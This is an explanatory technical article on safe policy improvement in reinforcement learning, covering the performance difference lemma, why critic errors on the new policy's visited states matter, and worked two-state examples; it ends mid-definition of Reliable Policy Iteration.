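# The chicken-and-egg problem in safe policy improvement: why value estimates must be accurate on the states the new policy will visit

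## Policies, values and the states a policy visits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. Most of its algorithms alternate between estimating how much reward each action leads to in the long run and shifting the agent's behaviour towards the actions with the highest estimates. But new behaviour takes the agent into new situations, and if the estimates are poor there, the shift can lower the agent's reward. The chicken-and-egg problem of safe policy improvement is that the agent needs accurate estimates for the situations it will meet after the shift, but its data come from before the shift.

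### States, actions and values

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The environment then draws the next state from a probability distribution that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state.

The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as much of the theory assumes, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

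Two value functions do most of the work. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a survey of the field's theory, define both as expected returns. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, and $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$ for the return, they are

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0=s\,], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\,].$$

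$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from state $s$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, even if $\pi$ is unlikely to choose it, and following $\pi$ after that. The difference between them is the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. In every state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by $\pi$'s action probabilities, so an action with a positive advantage is better than $\pi$'s average action in that state.

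### Which states a policy visits

A policy also determines where the agent spends its time. The discounted visitation distribution records this:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Summing over actions gives the distribution over states alone, $d^\pi(s)$. To draw a state from $d^\pi$, one can run the policy, stop at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and take the state where the run stops. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) uses this method in its algorithm.

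A world has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent starts in A and receives a reward of 0.5 for each step it stays there. Crossing to B gives no reward, and the agent cannot return. Once in B, it receives 0.2 per step forever. The agent's only decision is whether to cross.

| Probability of crossing, at each step in A | Share of discounted visits in B | Expected return from A |
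|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 4.71 |
| 0.10 | 47% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.80 |

When the probability of one action rises from 1% to 10%, state B goes from being rarely visited to accounting for nearly half of all visits, although the agent's behaviour in B is unchanged.

Learning can also make an agent visit some states much less often. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which the agent adjusts its action probabilities by gradient ascent. It starts by spending 80% of its time in state $i$ and 20% in state $j$. Learning at $i$ makes it loop there more often, and the long-run share of $j$ drops as low as $10^{-7}$, or one visit in ten million steps. The agent has to visit $j$ to learn what to do there, so its progress stalls on a very long plateau.

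### Exact policy iteration

Policy iteration, an algorithm from 1960, repeats two steps. The first, policy evaluation, computes $Q^\pi$ exactly. If the transition probabilities are known, this can be done by solving a system of linear equations. The second, policy improvement, replaces $\pi$ with the greedy policy $\pi'$, which takes the action with the largest $Q^\pi$ in every state.

Why should the greedy policy be better? By construction,

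$$Q^\pi(s,\pi'(s)) \ge V^\pi(s) \quad \text{in every state } s.$$

In words, following $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ from then on is at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout. The same inequality holds in the state where that step lands, so taking a second step of $\pi'$ before returning to $\pi$ does not lower the value either. Repeating this argument pushes the return to $\pi$ further into the future, where discounting shrinks its contribution toward zero. In the limit, $\pi'$ is followed forever, so $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state.

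Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove this in the textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning*. They also show that each round multiplies the largest remaining gap to the optimal values by at most $\gamma$. Belomestny and colleagues report a bound that puts the policy within $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal in every state after $k$ rounds. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap after fifty rounds is at most about 0.05.

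In the two-state world, the policy that crosses 1% of the time has values $Q(\text{stay}) = 4.74$ and $Q(\text{cross}) = 1.80$ in A. The greedy policy therefore always stays, and the return rises from 4.71 to 5.

The proof uses the inequality at each state $\pi'$ visits, since $\pi'$ now chooses the actions. Exact evaluation makes the inequality true at every state, so there is no need to identify the ones $\pi'$ visits.

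### Approximate policy iteration

Exact evaluation is hopeless when the states are chess positions or transcripts of conversations. There are far too many of them to list, and usually the agent does not know the transition probabilities anyway. Approximate policy iteration keeps the two steps but puts a learned estimate $q$, the critic, in the place of $Q^\pi$. The agent runs $\pi$ for a while, records what happened, and fits a function approximator (a linear formula, say, or a neural network) to the records. For state values, a typical fit makes this sum as small as it can:

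$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\big(V^\pi(s) - v(s)\big)^2.$$

Here $v$ is the estimate and $\mu$ is the training distribution. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) points out that most standard algorithms that learn from the current policy's data implicitly use the distribution of states that policy visits as $\mu$.

A state that $\pi$ rarely visits adds almost nothing to the sum, so an approximator with limited capacity gives up accuracy there to gain it elsewhere. Even a very flexible approximator has few samples from which to learn that state's value. Errors therefore tend to be smallest where the data are dense.

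*Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2013) gives an example with four states, numbered 0 to 3, and a choice of R or L in each. Under the policy RRRR, the agent spends 89% of its time in state 3 and about 0.1% in state 0, so state 3 gets nearly 800 times as much weight as state 0 when the values are fitted. The resulting estimate is much better for states 2 and 3 than for states 0 and 1, and it wrongly ranks state 0 above state 1. The greedy policy for that estimate is LLLL. By symmetry, the greedy policy for LLLL's estimate is RRRR, so the algorithm alternates between two suboptimal policies forever. When Koller and Parr used the same approximator but weighted all four states equally, the ranking was correct, and the algorithm moved to RLLL and then to the optimal policy, RRLL.

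The two-state world shows how abrupt the failure can be. Suppose the critic is accurate about staying in A but has little data from B, and estimates B's value as 6 when the true value is 2. (With only two states, a lookup table would soon correct this error, but it illustrates what happens in large problems.) The critic's estimate for crossing is then $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, which exceeds the 4.74 for staying. The greedy policy therefore crosses immediately, and the return falls from 4.71 to 1.80.

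A small change in the critic can also greatly change which states the agent visits. When the critic's estimate for B rises from 5.2 to 5.3, the agent goes to B on the first step instead of staying in A for good, which moves 90% of its visits.

One guarantee still holds when the value estimate is approximate. As Kakade and Langford recount, if the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the greedy policy is worse than $\pi$ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in any state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 198, so if returns go up to 100, an error of 0.1 can still lead to a loss of almost 20. Fitting the estimate to sampled data does not control $\varepsilon$, because it is the worst error over all states.

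In 2002, Kakade and Langford described the difficulty as a "measure mismatch" between the states that the current policy visits and those that a better policy would visit. They derived it from an identity now known as the performance difference lemma. Sandhu and Parr use the phrase "chicken-and-egg" in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, a preprint from May 2026 that the Reinforcement Learning Journal published the same year.

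In their account, a large error at a rare state can lead to a bad choice of action there, which would do little harm if the state stayed rare. But the update also changes the policy in other states, and those changes may send the agent to the rare state often. The best data for fitting the current policy's critic would therefore come from the next policy, which does not exist until the agent has fitted the critic. Sandhu and Parr propose collecting data with a provisional next policy before committing to it.

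### Measuring how far apart two policies are

The methods for making updates reliable all compare an old policy with a new one, or learn about one policy from another's data. The target policy is the one whose values the critic estimates, and the behavioural policy is the one that collects the data. In the examples below, when in state A, the old policy stays with probability 0.99 and crosses with probability 0.01, while the new policy stays with 0.90 and crosses with 0.10.

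| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities | ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09 |
| KL divergence, new from old | The average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of new probability over old | 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 0.14 |
| Importance ratio | An action's probability under one policy divided by its probability under the other | Crossing: 0.10/0.01 = 10. Staying: 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91 |
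| On-policy data | Data that the target policy itself collects | With the new policy as target, 1,000 of its own decisions in A include about 100 crossings |
| Off-policy data | Data that a different behavioural policy collects | 1,000 of the old policy's decisions in A include about 10 crossings, each with a weight of 10 |

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. The divergence of the old policy from the new one is about 0.07 here, half the figure in the table. Total variation distance is the same in either order and never exceeds 1.

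The off-policy row shows both the benefit and the drawback of importance ratios. Ten crossings, each with weight 10, give the right total on average, but they carry only ten crossings' worth of information. Correcting for a sequence of actions requires multiplying their ratios, so ten actions with a ratio of 2 each produce a weight of 1,024. Ratios cannot correct for a failure of coverage, where the behavioural policy never takes an action, because there is no data on that action to reweight.

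The same distances can be measured between visitation distributions, where they can be much larger. The old and new policies differ by only 0.09 in total variation at state A, but their distributions over states differ by 0.39, because the agent has another small chance of crossing at every step.

### What "safe" means

In this literature, an update from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is safe if the expected return does not fall by more than a stated margin (often zero), either with certainty or with a stated probability. *Deep SPI* (2025), for example, deals with agents that plan inside a learned model of their environment. It guarantees that the real gain over the behavioural policy is at least the gain in the model minus an error term $\zeta$. If the gain in the model is 0.5 and $\zeta$ is 0.7, the real return may fall, but by no more than 0.2.

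Expected return is an average, so individual runs can go badly after a safe update. A safe update can also cause physical or social harm. For example, if a household robot's reward function ignores broken vases, an update can be safe in this sense even if it leads the robot to break more of them.

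## Why improvement depends on accuracy at the new policy's states

An update from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is safe, with a margin of zero, if $V^{\pi'}(s_0) \geq V^\pi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. An exact formula gives the difference between these values by combining the old policy's advantages with the new policy's visits, but problems arise when an agent has to use estimates in the formula.

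### The performance difference lemma

For any two policies, however different,

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) = V^\pi(s_0) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi'}(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

The sum is the old policy's advantage averaged over the new policy's visits. It measures how much better the new policy's actions are, on average, than the old policy's usual behaviour in the same states. The discounted number of steps in a run is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by this factor turns the average per step into a total.

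The proof needs only a few lines. Let the agent follow $\pi'$ from $s_0$, and at each step compare what the old policy's value function promised before the step with what the agent has after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t).$$

For a given state and action, the first two terms average to $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, so $\delta_t$ averages to the advantage $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. Now add up the $\delta_t$ along the run, with discounts:

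$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t + \big(\gamma V^\pi(s_1) - V^\pi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2 V^\pi(s_2) - \gamma V^\pi(s_1)\big) + \cdots$$

Each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, except for $V^\pi(s_0)$, which appears only with a minus. This leaves the return of the run minus $V^\pi(s_0)$. Averaging over many runs of $\pi'$ turns this into $V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0)$ and the left-hand side into the discounted sum of expected advantages. Grouping that sum by state and action instead of by time step gives the lemma.

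The states that the new policy $\pi'$ visits matter at the averaging step, because the rewards average to $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$ only if they come from runs of $\pi'$.

The two-state world provides a check on the lemma. When the agent switches from crossing 1% of the time to crossing at once, 10% of its discounted visits fall on the crossing, where the advantage is $1.80 - 4.71 = -2.91$. The other 90% fall on state B, where the advantage is zero because the agent has no choice. By the lemma, the value changes by $10 \times 0.10 \times (-2.91) = -2.91$, which matches the drop from 4.71 to 1.80.

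Kakade and Langford proved the lemma in this form in 2002. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard, who published policy iteration in 1960. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes the lemma as implicit in several earlier analyses.

The formula can use the old policy's visits instead of the new policy's unknown ones, because the lemma holds for any pair of policies and so the two can swap roles. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* uses this version, which averages over the states that $\pi$ visits. The agent can sample those states as much as it likes, but the values in this version are $Q^{\pi'}$, the new policy's, which the agent doesn't know.

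### An example with two decisions

This example, constructed for this reference, has two steps and no discounting. In $s_0$, "left" ends the episode with a reward of 0.5, and "right" leads to $s_1$ with no reward. In $s_1$, action $a$ gives a reward of 0.6 and action $b$ gives none. The old policy goes right 1% of the time, and in $s_1$ it chooses $b$ 10% of the time. Its average return is 0.5004.

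The critic is exact except that it gives $b$ the value 1. The greedy policy therefore goes right ($0.54 > 0.50$), then plays $b$ ($1 > 0.60$) and earns nothing.

| State and action | True value under the old policy | Critic's estimate | Visits per episode, old policy | Visits per episode, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 |
| $s_0$, right | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 1 |
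| $s_1$, $a$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.009 | 0 |
| $s_1$, $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

*Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) gives a version of the lemma for tasks with a fixed number of steps. This version adds up the expected advantages at each step, with no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Going right has an advantage of $0.54 - 0.5004 = 0.0396$. The old policy's value in $s_1$ is 0.54, so playing $b$ there has an advantage of $-0.54$. The sum is $-0.5004$, so the new policy loses all of the old policy's return.

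If the agent changes only its behaviour in $s_0$, it always goes right and then plays $a$ 90% of the time, for a return of 0.54, a gain of 0.0396. If it changes only its behaviour in $s_1$, the loss is just 0.0054, because it reaches $s_1$ in one episode in a hundred. If it makes both changes, it loses 0.5004. The critic was correct about going right, but acting on that estimate takes the agent to $s_1$ in every episode, where the critic's mistake about $b$ lowers the return each time.

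A better update was available. Going right and playing $a$ would have gained $0.0396 + 0.06 = 0.0996$.

### Putting the critic into the formula

The agent does not know $Q^\pi$, so it has to use $q$. Sandhu and Parr define two quantities for this. One is the critic's average absolute error under some distribution $\mu$ over states and actions:

$$\varepsilon(\mu, q) = \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\big|Q^\pi(s,a) - q(s,a)\big|.$$

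The other is the estimated expected advantage, which is the lemma's average with $q$ in the place of $Q^\pi$:

$$\mathbb{A} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi'}}\big[q(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\big].$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the true value, not the critic's estimate. The agent therefore cannot compute $\mathbb{A}$ from its critic, and $\mathbb{A}$ is used for proofs. The greedy policy still maximises $q(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ in every state, because $V^\pi(s)$ is the same for all actions there and does not affect their ranking.

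To connect the two, write $Q^\pi$ as $q + (Q^\pi - q)$ inside the lemma:

$$(1-\gamma)\big(V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0)\big) = \mathbb{A} + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi'}}\big[Q^\pi(s,a) - q(s,a)\big].$$

So far this is an equality. The last term is an average of signed errors, and its size cannot exceed the average of the absolute errors, $\varepsilon(d^{\pi'}, q)$. Hence Theorem 3.3 of Sandhu and Parr:

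$$\frac{\mathbb{A} - \varepsilon(d^{\pi'},q)}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{A} + \varepsilon(d^{\pi'},q)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The update is certain to improve the policy if the average estimated advantage exceeds the critic's average error, where both averages are over the states the new policy visits. The theorem does not involve the old policy's visits.

In the example, the estimated advantages are 0.0396 for going right and $1 - 0.54 = 0.46$ for playing $b$, so $\mathbb{A} = 0.4996$. The critic's error over the new policy's visits is 1, so the lower bound is $0.4996 - 1 = -0.5004$. This equals the true change because the critic's only error is an overestimate, with no underestimate to offset it. In general the bound is pessimistic, since overestimates in some states can cancel underestimates in others.

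The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An update with $\varepsilon(d^{\pi'},q)$ larger than $\mathbb{A}$ may still raise the return, since the upper bound allows for it, but the improvement is no longer guaranteed.

### From the training data to the new policy's visits

Fitting the critic can at best make $\varepsilon(\mu, q)$ small, where $\mu$ is the training distribution, usually the old policy's visits. In the example, the old policy takes $b$ in $s_1$ once in a thousand episodes, so the critic's average error is $0.001 \times 1 = 0.001$ on the old policy's visits but 1 on the new policy's visits.

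Could the agent catch this with a validation set? In ordinary supervised learning it could. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, start their survey from that case: the error rate of a fixed classifier on held-out examples is close to its true error rate, and a standard inequality bounds the gap. With 10,000 held-out images, the measured rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% probability. But the guarantee covers only new images from the same source as the held-out ones. Held-out episodes from the old policy would put the critic's error at about 0.001, and they would be correct about the old policy. (There is also a 37% chance that a thousand such episodes contain no instance of $b$ at all, in which case the measured error is zero.)

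Sandhu and Parr's preprint describes the extreme case, in which a critic with no error on the states and actions the old policy visits can still produce a greedy policy that fails to improve. If we change the example so that the old policy never plays $b$, the critic's error on those visits is zero, but the greedy policy still goes right, plays $b$ and earns nothing.

#### How much the error can grow

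There are two simple ways to bound the error on the new visits by the error on the old ones. The first uses a ratio. Each state and action contributes to $\varepsilon(d^{\pi'},q)$ in proportion to $d^{\pi'}(s,a)$, and to $\varepsilon(\mu,q)$ in proportion to $\mu(s,a)$, so

$$\varepsilon(d^{\pi'},q) \;\le\; \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi'}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\;\varepsilon(\mu,q).$$

For action $b$ in $s_1$, the ratio is $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$. Multiplying the old error of 0.001 by this ratio gives 1, so the ratio accounts for all of the growth in error in the example. It is the product of two importance ratios, since the new policy is 100 times as likely to go right and, once in $s_1$, 10 times as likely to play $b$. Neither importance ratio is unusually large for a greedy update.

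Kakade and Langford use a ratio of the same kind, with an optimal policy's visits in the numerator, to bound how far their algorithm's final policy can be from optimal. In work on learning from fixed data, such a measure of mismatch is usually called a concentrability coefficient. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that guarantees degrade or become vacuous when this coefficient is large.

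The second way uses total variation distance, and it is the one that Sandhu and Parr take. When the same error function has two different averages under $\mu$ and $d^{\pi'}$, the averages can differ by at most the largest error times $\sum_{s,a}|d^{\pi'}(s,a) - \mu(s,a)|$, and that sum is twice the total variation distance. With rewards between 0 and 1, no true value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. Assume that no error does either. Then (Lemma 3.4)

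$$\varepsilon(d^{\pi'},q) \;\le\; \varepsilon(\mu,q) + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,d_{TV}(d^{\pi'},\mu).$$

The assumption is mild for a critic whose outputs stay within the range of possible values, but Sandhu and Parr acknowledge that deep networks do not guarantee this.

Substituting this into Theorem 3.3 gives their Corollary 3.6. If the two distributions are within $\delta$ of each other in total variation,

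$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{A}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\varepsilon(\mu,q)}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first penalty covers error on the training data, and the second covers the shift from the training data to the states the new policy visits. Earlier bounds of this type left out one of these penalties or handled it indirectly. Kakade and Langford assume a procedure that finds a nearly greedy policy for the training distribution, so the critic's error enters only through the quality of that procedure. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) assume exact advantages in their bound in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*.

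The two ways of bounding the growth in error have opposite weaknesses. The ratio is infinite if the data lack some action that the new policy takes. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, but the shift penalty in Corollary 3.6 does not shrink as the critic's fit improves. Under the ratio bound, cutting the training error from 0.001 to 0.0001 would guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on the new policy's visits.

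The problem disappears when the critic fits the true values perfectly. Barua and Khodadadian study a case where a linear formula can represent the true values exactly and the fit leaves no error under a distribution that gives every state and action some weight. Because every weight is positive, the weighted sum of squared errors can be zero only if each error is zero. The critic is therefore exact everywhere, and it makes no difference which distribution the agent used. Real critics learn from finite data, where, they add, this no longer holds and the analysis has to account for estimation error and coverage.

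#### How loose the bound is

The shift penalty is very large for long horizons. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the coefficient $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 20,000, although no return exceeds 100. If the estimated gain in return, $\mathbb{A}/(1-\gamma)$, is 10 and the critic is perfect on its training data, the corollary guarantees an improvement only if the distributions are within 0.0005 of each other.

Much of this is slack, because the lemma assumes the largest possible critic error for every shift in visits. In the two-decision example, with visits counted per episode, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 2.989 for the error on the new visits. This is three times the true figure, because the maximum error is also applied to the extra visits to "right", where the critic is exact.

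Practical algorithms often make much larger policy changes than the corollary covers. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) pulls each new policy towards a target that may differ from the previous policy by up to 0.46 in total variation in any state. Sandhu and Parr point out that a change of that size makes the bound vacuous. Such updates may still work, but if they do, the reason must be something the bound leaves out. The obvious candidate is that the critic's errors at the states the new policy visits are much smaller than the worst case.

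#### Factors of $1-\gamma$ in different papers

These bounds use different units in different papers, so the units need checking before the bounds are compared. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so that no value exceeds the largest reward, but Sandhu and Parr do not. Some papers also leave visits as discounted counts, which add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1.

| Source | Largest possible value, for rewards up to 1 | Visits add up to | Factor in the lemma |
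|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | $1$ | $1$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Sandhu and Parr | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $1$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Schulman and colleagues | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | none |
| Barua and Khodadadian | $H$, the number of steps | $1$ at each step | none |

The lemma looks the same in the first two rows because the rescaling multiplies both sides by $1-\gamma$. The rescaling does change bounds that insert the largest possible value. In Kakade and Langford's units, the shift penalty in Corollary 3.6 is $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which has one fewer factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but the guarantee is equally strong.

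### Why the agent cannot sample the new visits first

Corollary 3.6 holds for any training distribution $\mu$, and choosing $\mu = d^{\pi'}$ would make the shift penalty zero. But the agent computes $\pi'$ from the critic, so it cannot sample from $d^{\pi'}$ before fitting the critic. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help, because they determine $d^{\pi'}$ only once $\pi'$ is given.

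The agent can compute a provisional $\pi'$, run it, and refit the critic with the new data, but the refitted critic generally has a different greedy policy, which visits different state-action pairs. In the example this works out well, because one episode of going right and playing $b$ shows that $b$ gives no reward. The greedy policy then goes right and plays $a$, for which the critic happens to be exact already. If the critic had also overrated a third action in $s_1$, the new greedy policy might have chosen that action instead, and the agent would again have lacked the data it needed. The provisional runs also lose reward, since each episode that tests $b$ earns 0 instead of about 0.5.

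Improving a policy is difficult even with a perfect critic, because the states visited depend on the policy. Schulman and colleagues note that this dependence makes the exact formula for the gain hard to optimise directly, since each candidate policy has its own distribution of visited states. Barua and Khodadadian describe the same dependence in tasks with a fixed number of steps, where changing the decision rule at one step can change the distribution of states at every later step.

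For very small updates, though, the old policy's visits are good enough. In the two-state world, we can estimate the change in return by weighting the exact advantages by the old policy's visits.

| Change in the probability of crossing | True change in return | Estimate from the old policy's visits |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 1.1% | −0.0267 | −0.0269 |
| From 1% to 10% | −1.39 | −2.42 |

The estimate is off by less than 1% for the small step and by about 74% for the large one. The relative error shrinks towards zero as the step does, so methods that follow the gradient in tiny steps, or mix a little of a new policy into the old one, can work with data they already have. Schulman and colleagues observe that a small enough step in a direction that looks good will raise the return, but that this gives no guidance on how large a step the agent can take.

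## Which errors matter and which do not

Sandhu and Parr's condition is sufficient, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy an update needs on the new policy's visits. We can test this with the two-decision example, where the old policy earns 0.5004 and the best policy, which goes right and plays $a$, earns 0.60. In each row below, the critic makes one mistake and its other values are exact. The error columns add up the errors over the visits in an average episode.

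| The critic's mistake | Greedy policy | Return | Error on old visits | Error on new visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ at 1, true value 0 | right, $b$ | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| $b$ at 0.5, true value 0 | right, $a$ | 0.60 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| $a$ at 0.3, true value 0.60 | right, $a$ | 0.60 | 0.0027 | 0.3 |
| "right" at 0.40, true value 0.54 | left | 0.50 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| $a$ at −0.1, true value 0.60 | right, $b$ | 0 | 0.0063 | 0 |

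Valuing $b$ at 0.5 is a large mistake, but it does no harm because $a$ still ranks first. Valuing $a$ at 0.3 is also a harmless mistake, even though the new policy takes $a$ every time. The estimated advantage is then $0.0396 + (0.3 - 0.54) = -0.2004$, so Theorem 3.3 cannot rule out a loss of 0.5004, yet the update is the best one available. Value estimates therefore don't have to be accurate on the new policy's visits for the update to be a good one.

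If the critic values "right" at 0.40 or $a$ at −0.1, its estimates are exact for every action the new policy takes, but the return still falls. In the first case the loss is only 0.0004, because the agent gives up an option that the old policy used 1% of the time. In the second case the agent loses its entire return. This does not contradict the theorem, which also requires the estimated advantage to exceed the error, because the estimated advantages here are −0.0004 and −0.5004. Both errors concern actions that the new policy does not take in states that it visits. To guarantee that a greedy update does not lower the return, the critic must be accurate for every action in those states.

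### Worst case, old visits and new visits

Let $e(s)$ be the critic's largest error among the actions in state $s$. The critic may overrate the greedy action by up to $e(s)$ and underrate a better one by up to $e(s)$, so the greedy action's true value is at most $2e(s)$ below the best. Its advantage is then at least $-2e(s)$, and the performance difference lemma gives

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \;\ge\; -\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}\big[e(s)\big].$$

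Replacing the average with the maximum over all states gives the worst-case guarantee that Kakade and Langford describe. Their bound, $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, has an extra factor of $\gamma$ because the agent estimates state values and looks one step ahead, which discounts the error before it affects the choice of action. They also multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, but this doesn't change the formula because it scales the loss and $\varepsilon$ equally.

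The worst-case guarantee can be applied without knowing which states the new policy will visit, but a large error in one state can make it useless. If the critic is off by 50 in a single state that no sensible policy reaches, the guarantee at $\gamma = 0.99$ allows a loss of 9,900, even though no return exceeds 100.

Kakade and Langford consider the error averaged over the old policy's states, which the agent can sample. They show that if the average of the largest error per state is below $\varepsilon/2$, the greedy policy's average advantage *on those same states* is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For instance, when the critic values $b$ at 1, the greedy policy's average advantage on the old states is $0.0396 - 0.01 \times 0.54 = 0.0342$, and the best possible is 0.0402. The update looks almost ideal by this measure but loses 0.5004, so the result can justify only a small step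 towards the greedy policy.

An agent can settle on the worse of two policies even when its critic has no error on the states the old policy visits. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* gives an example in which the agent starts in state A and can go left through B and D, for a total reward of 0, or right through C and E, for a total of 2. The approximator must give B and E the same value, and C and D the same value. Neither route passes through both states in a pair, so the fit is perfect on whichever route the agent takes.

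- When the agent goes right, E has a value of 3 and C has a value of 2. B therefore also gets 3, and left looks better.
- When the agent goes left, B has a value of 0 and D has a value of −1. C therefore also gets −1, and left still looks better.

The agent ends up going left forever, whichever way it went at first.

### Ranking and the action gap

A greedy policy depends only on how the critic ranks the actions within each state. Adding 100 to every action's value in a state would make the critic much less accurate but leave the policy unchanged. The error needed to change the greedy action depends on the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) notes that errors of size $\Lambda$ can change the greedy action only where the gap is at most $2\Lambda$.

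The gap in $s_1$ is 0.60, so errors below 0.30 cannot reverse the choice. The gap in $s_0$ is 0.04, so errors just above 0.02 can reverse the choice, but the reversal loses only 0.04 in value per visit. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a larger gap makes a wrong choice less likely but increases the loss from it. Its algorithm chooses the next policy by training a classifier to pick actions, and it weights each mistake by the gap.

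Errors therefore do the most damage when they are about as large as the gap, as *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes. Even tiny gaps can matter, because a loss of 0.01 at every step adds up to 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. According to the same work, errors also spread from state to state, so a clearly bad action can look best if it leads to a region where the estimates are badly biased. This happens in the two-state world, where crossing is worse than staying by 2.94, a large gap, but looks better because the critic overrates state B by 4.

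One response is to widen the gaps. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) does this by changing the rule for updating values, without changing which policy is optimal. In its experiments, this change significantly improved the performance of greedy policies based on approximate values.

### Why overestimates are more dangerous

With two actions, overrating the bad one and underrating the good one can have the same effect, as the table shows. With more actions, overestimates can do more harm than underestimates. Suppose one action is worth 0.6 and nine others are worth nothing. If each estimate has an independent 10% chance of being too high by 1, the greedy policy picks a worthless action about 55% of the time, because overrating any of the nine can make it look better than the good action. If each estimate instead has a 10% chance of being too low by 1, the policy picks a worthless action only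 about 10% of the time, because only an error on the good action matters.

The critic's largest errors tend to be on actions that are rare in the data. If it overestimates the value of a rare action, the new policy may choose that action often, whereas an underestimated action stays rare. To guard against overestimates, methods that learn from fixed data often use deliberately low value estimates.

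Underestimates are also a problem because they can persist. An agent that values "right" at 0.40 goes left every time and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. An agent that is still learning will at least discover an overestimate once it acts on it.

Underestimating every value does not protect the agent either. The critic that values $a$ at −0.1 never exceeds a true value, but the agent still loses its whole return because the critic's values are inconsistent. It values "right" at 0.54 but the two actions that follow at only −0.1 and 0. If the low values in $s_1$ had also lowered the value of "right", the agent would have gone left and earned 0.50.

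### Reliable Policy Iteration

Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, turn this kind of consistency into an algorithm, Reliable Policy Iteration. For a critic $f$ and a policy $\pi$, let

$$(T_\pi f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s',a')\big],$$

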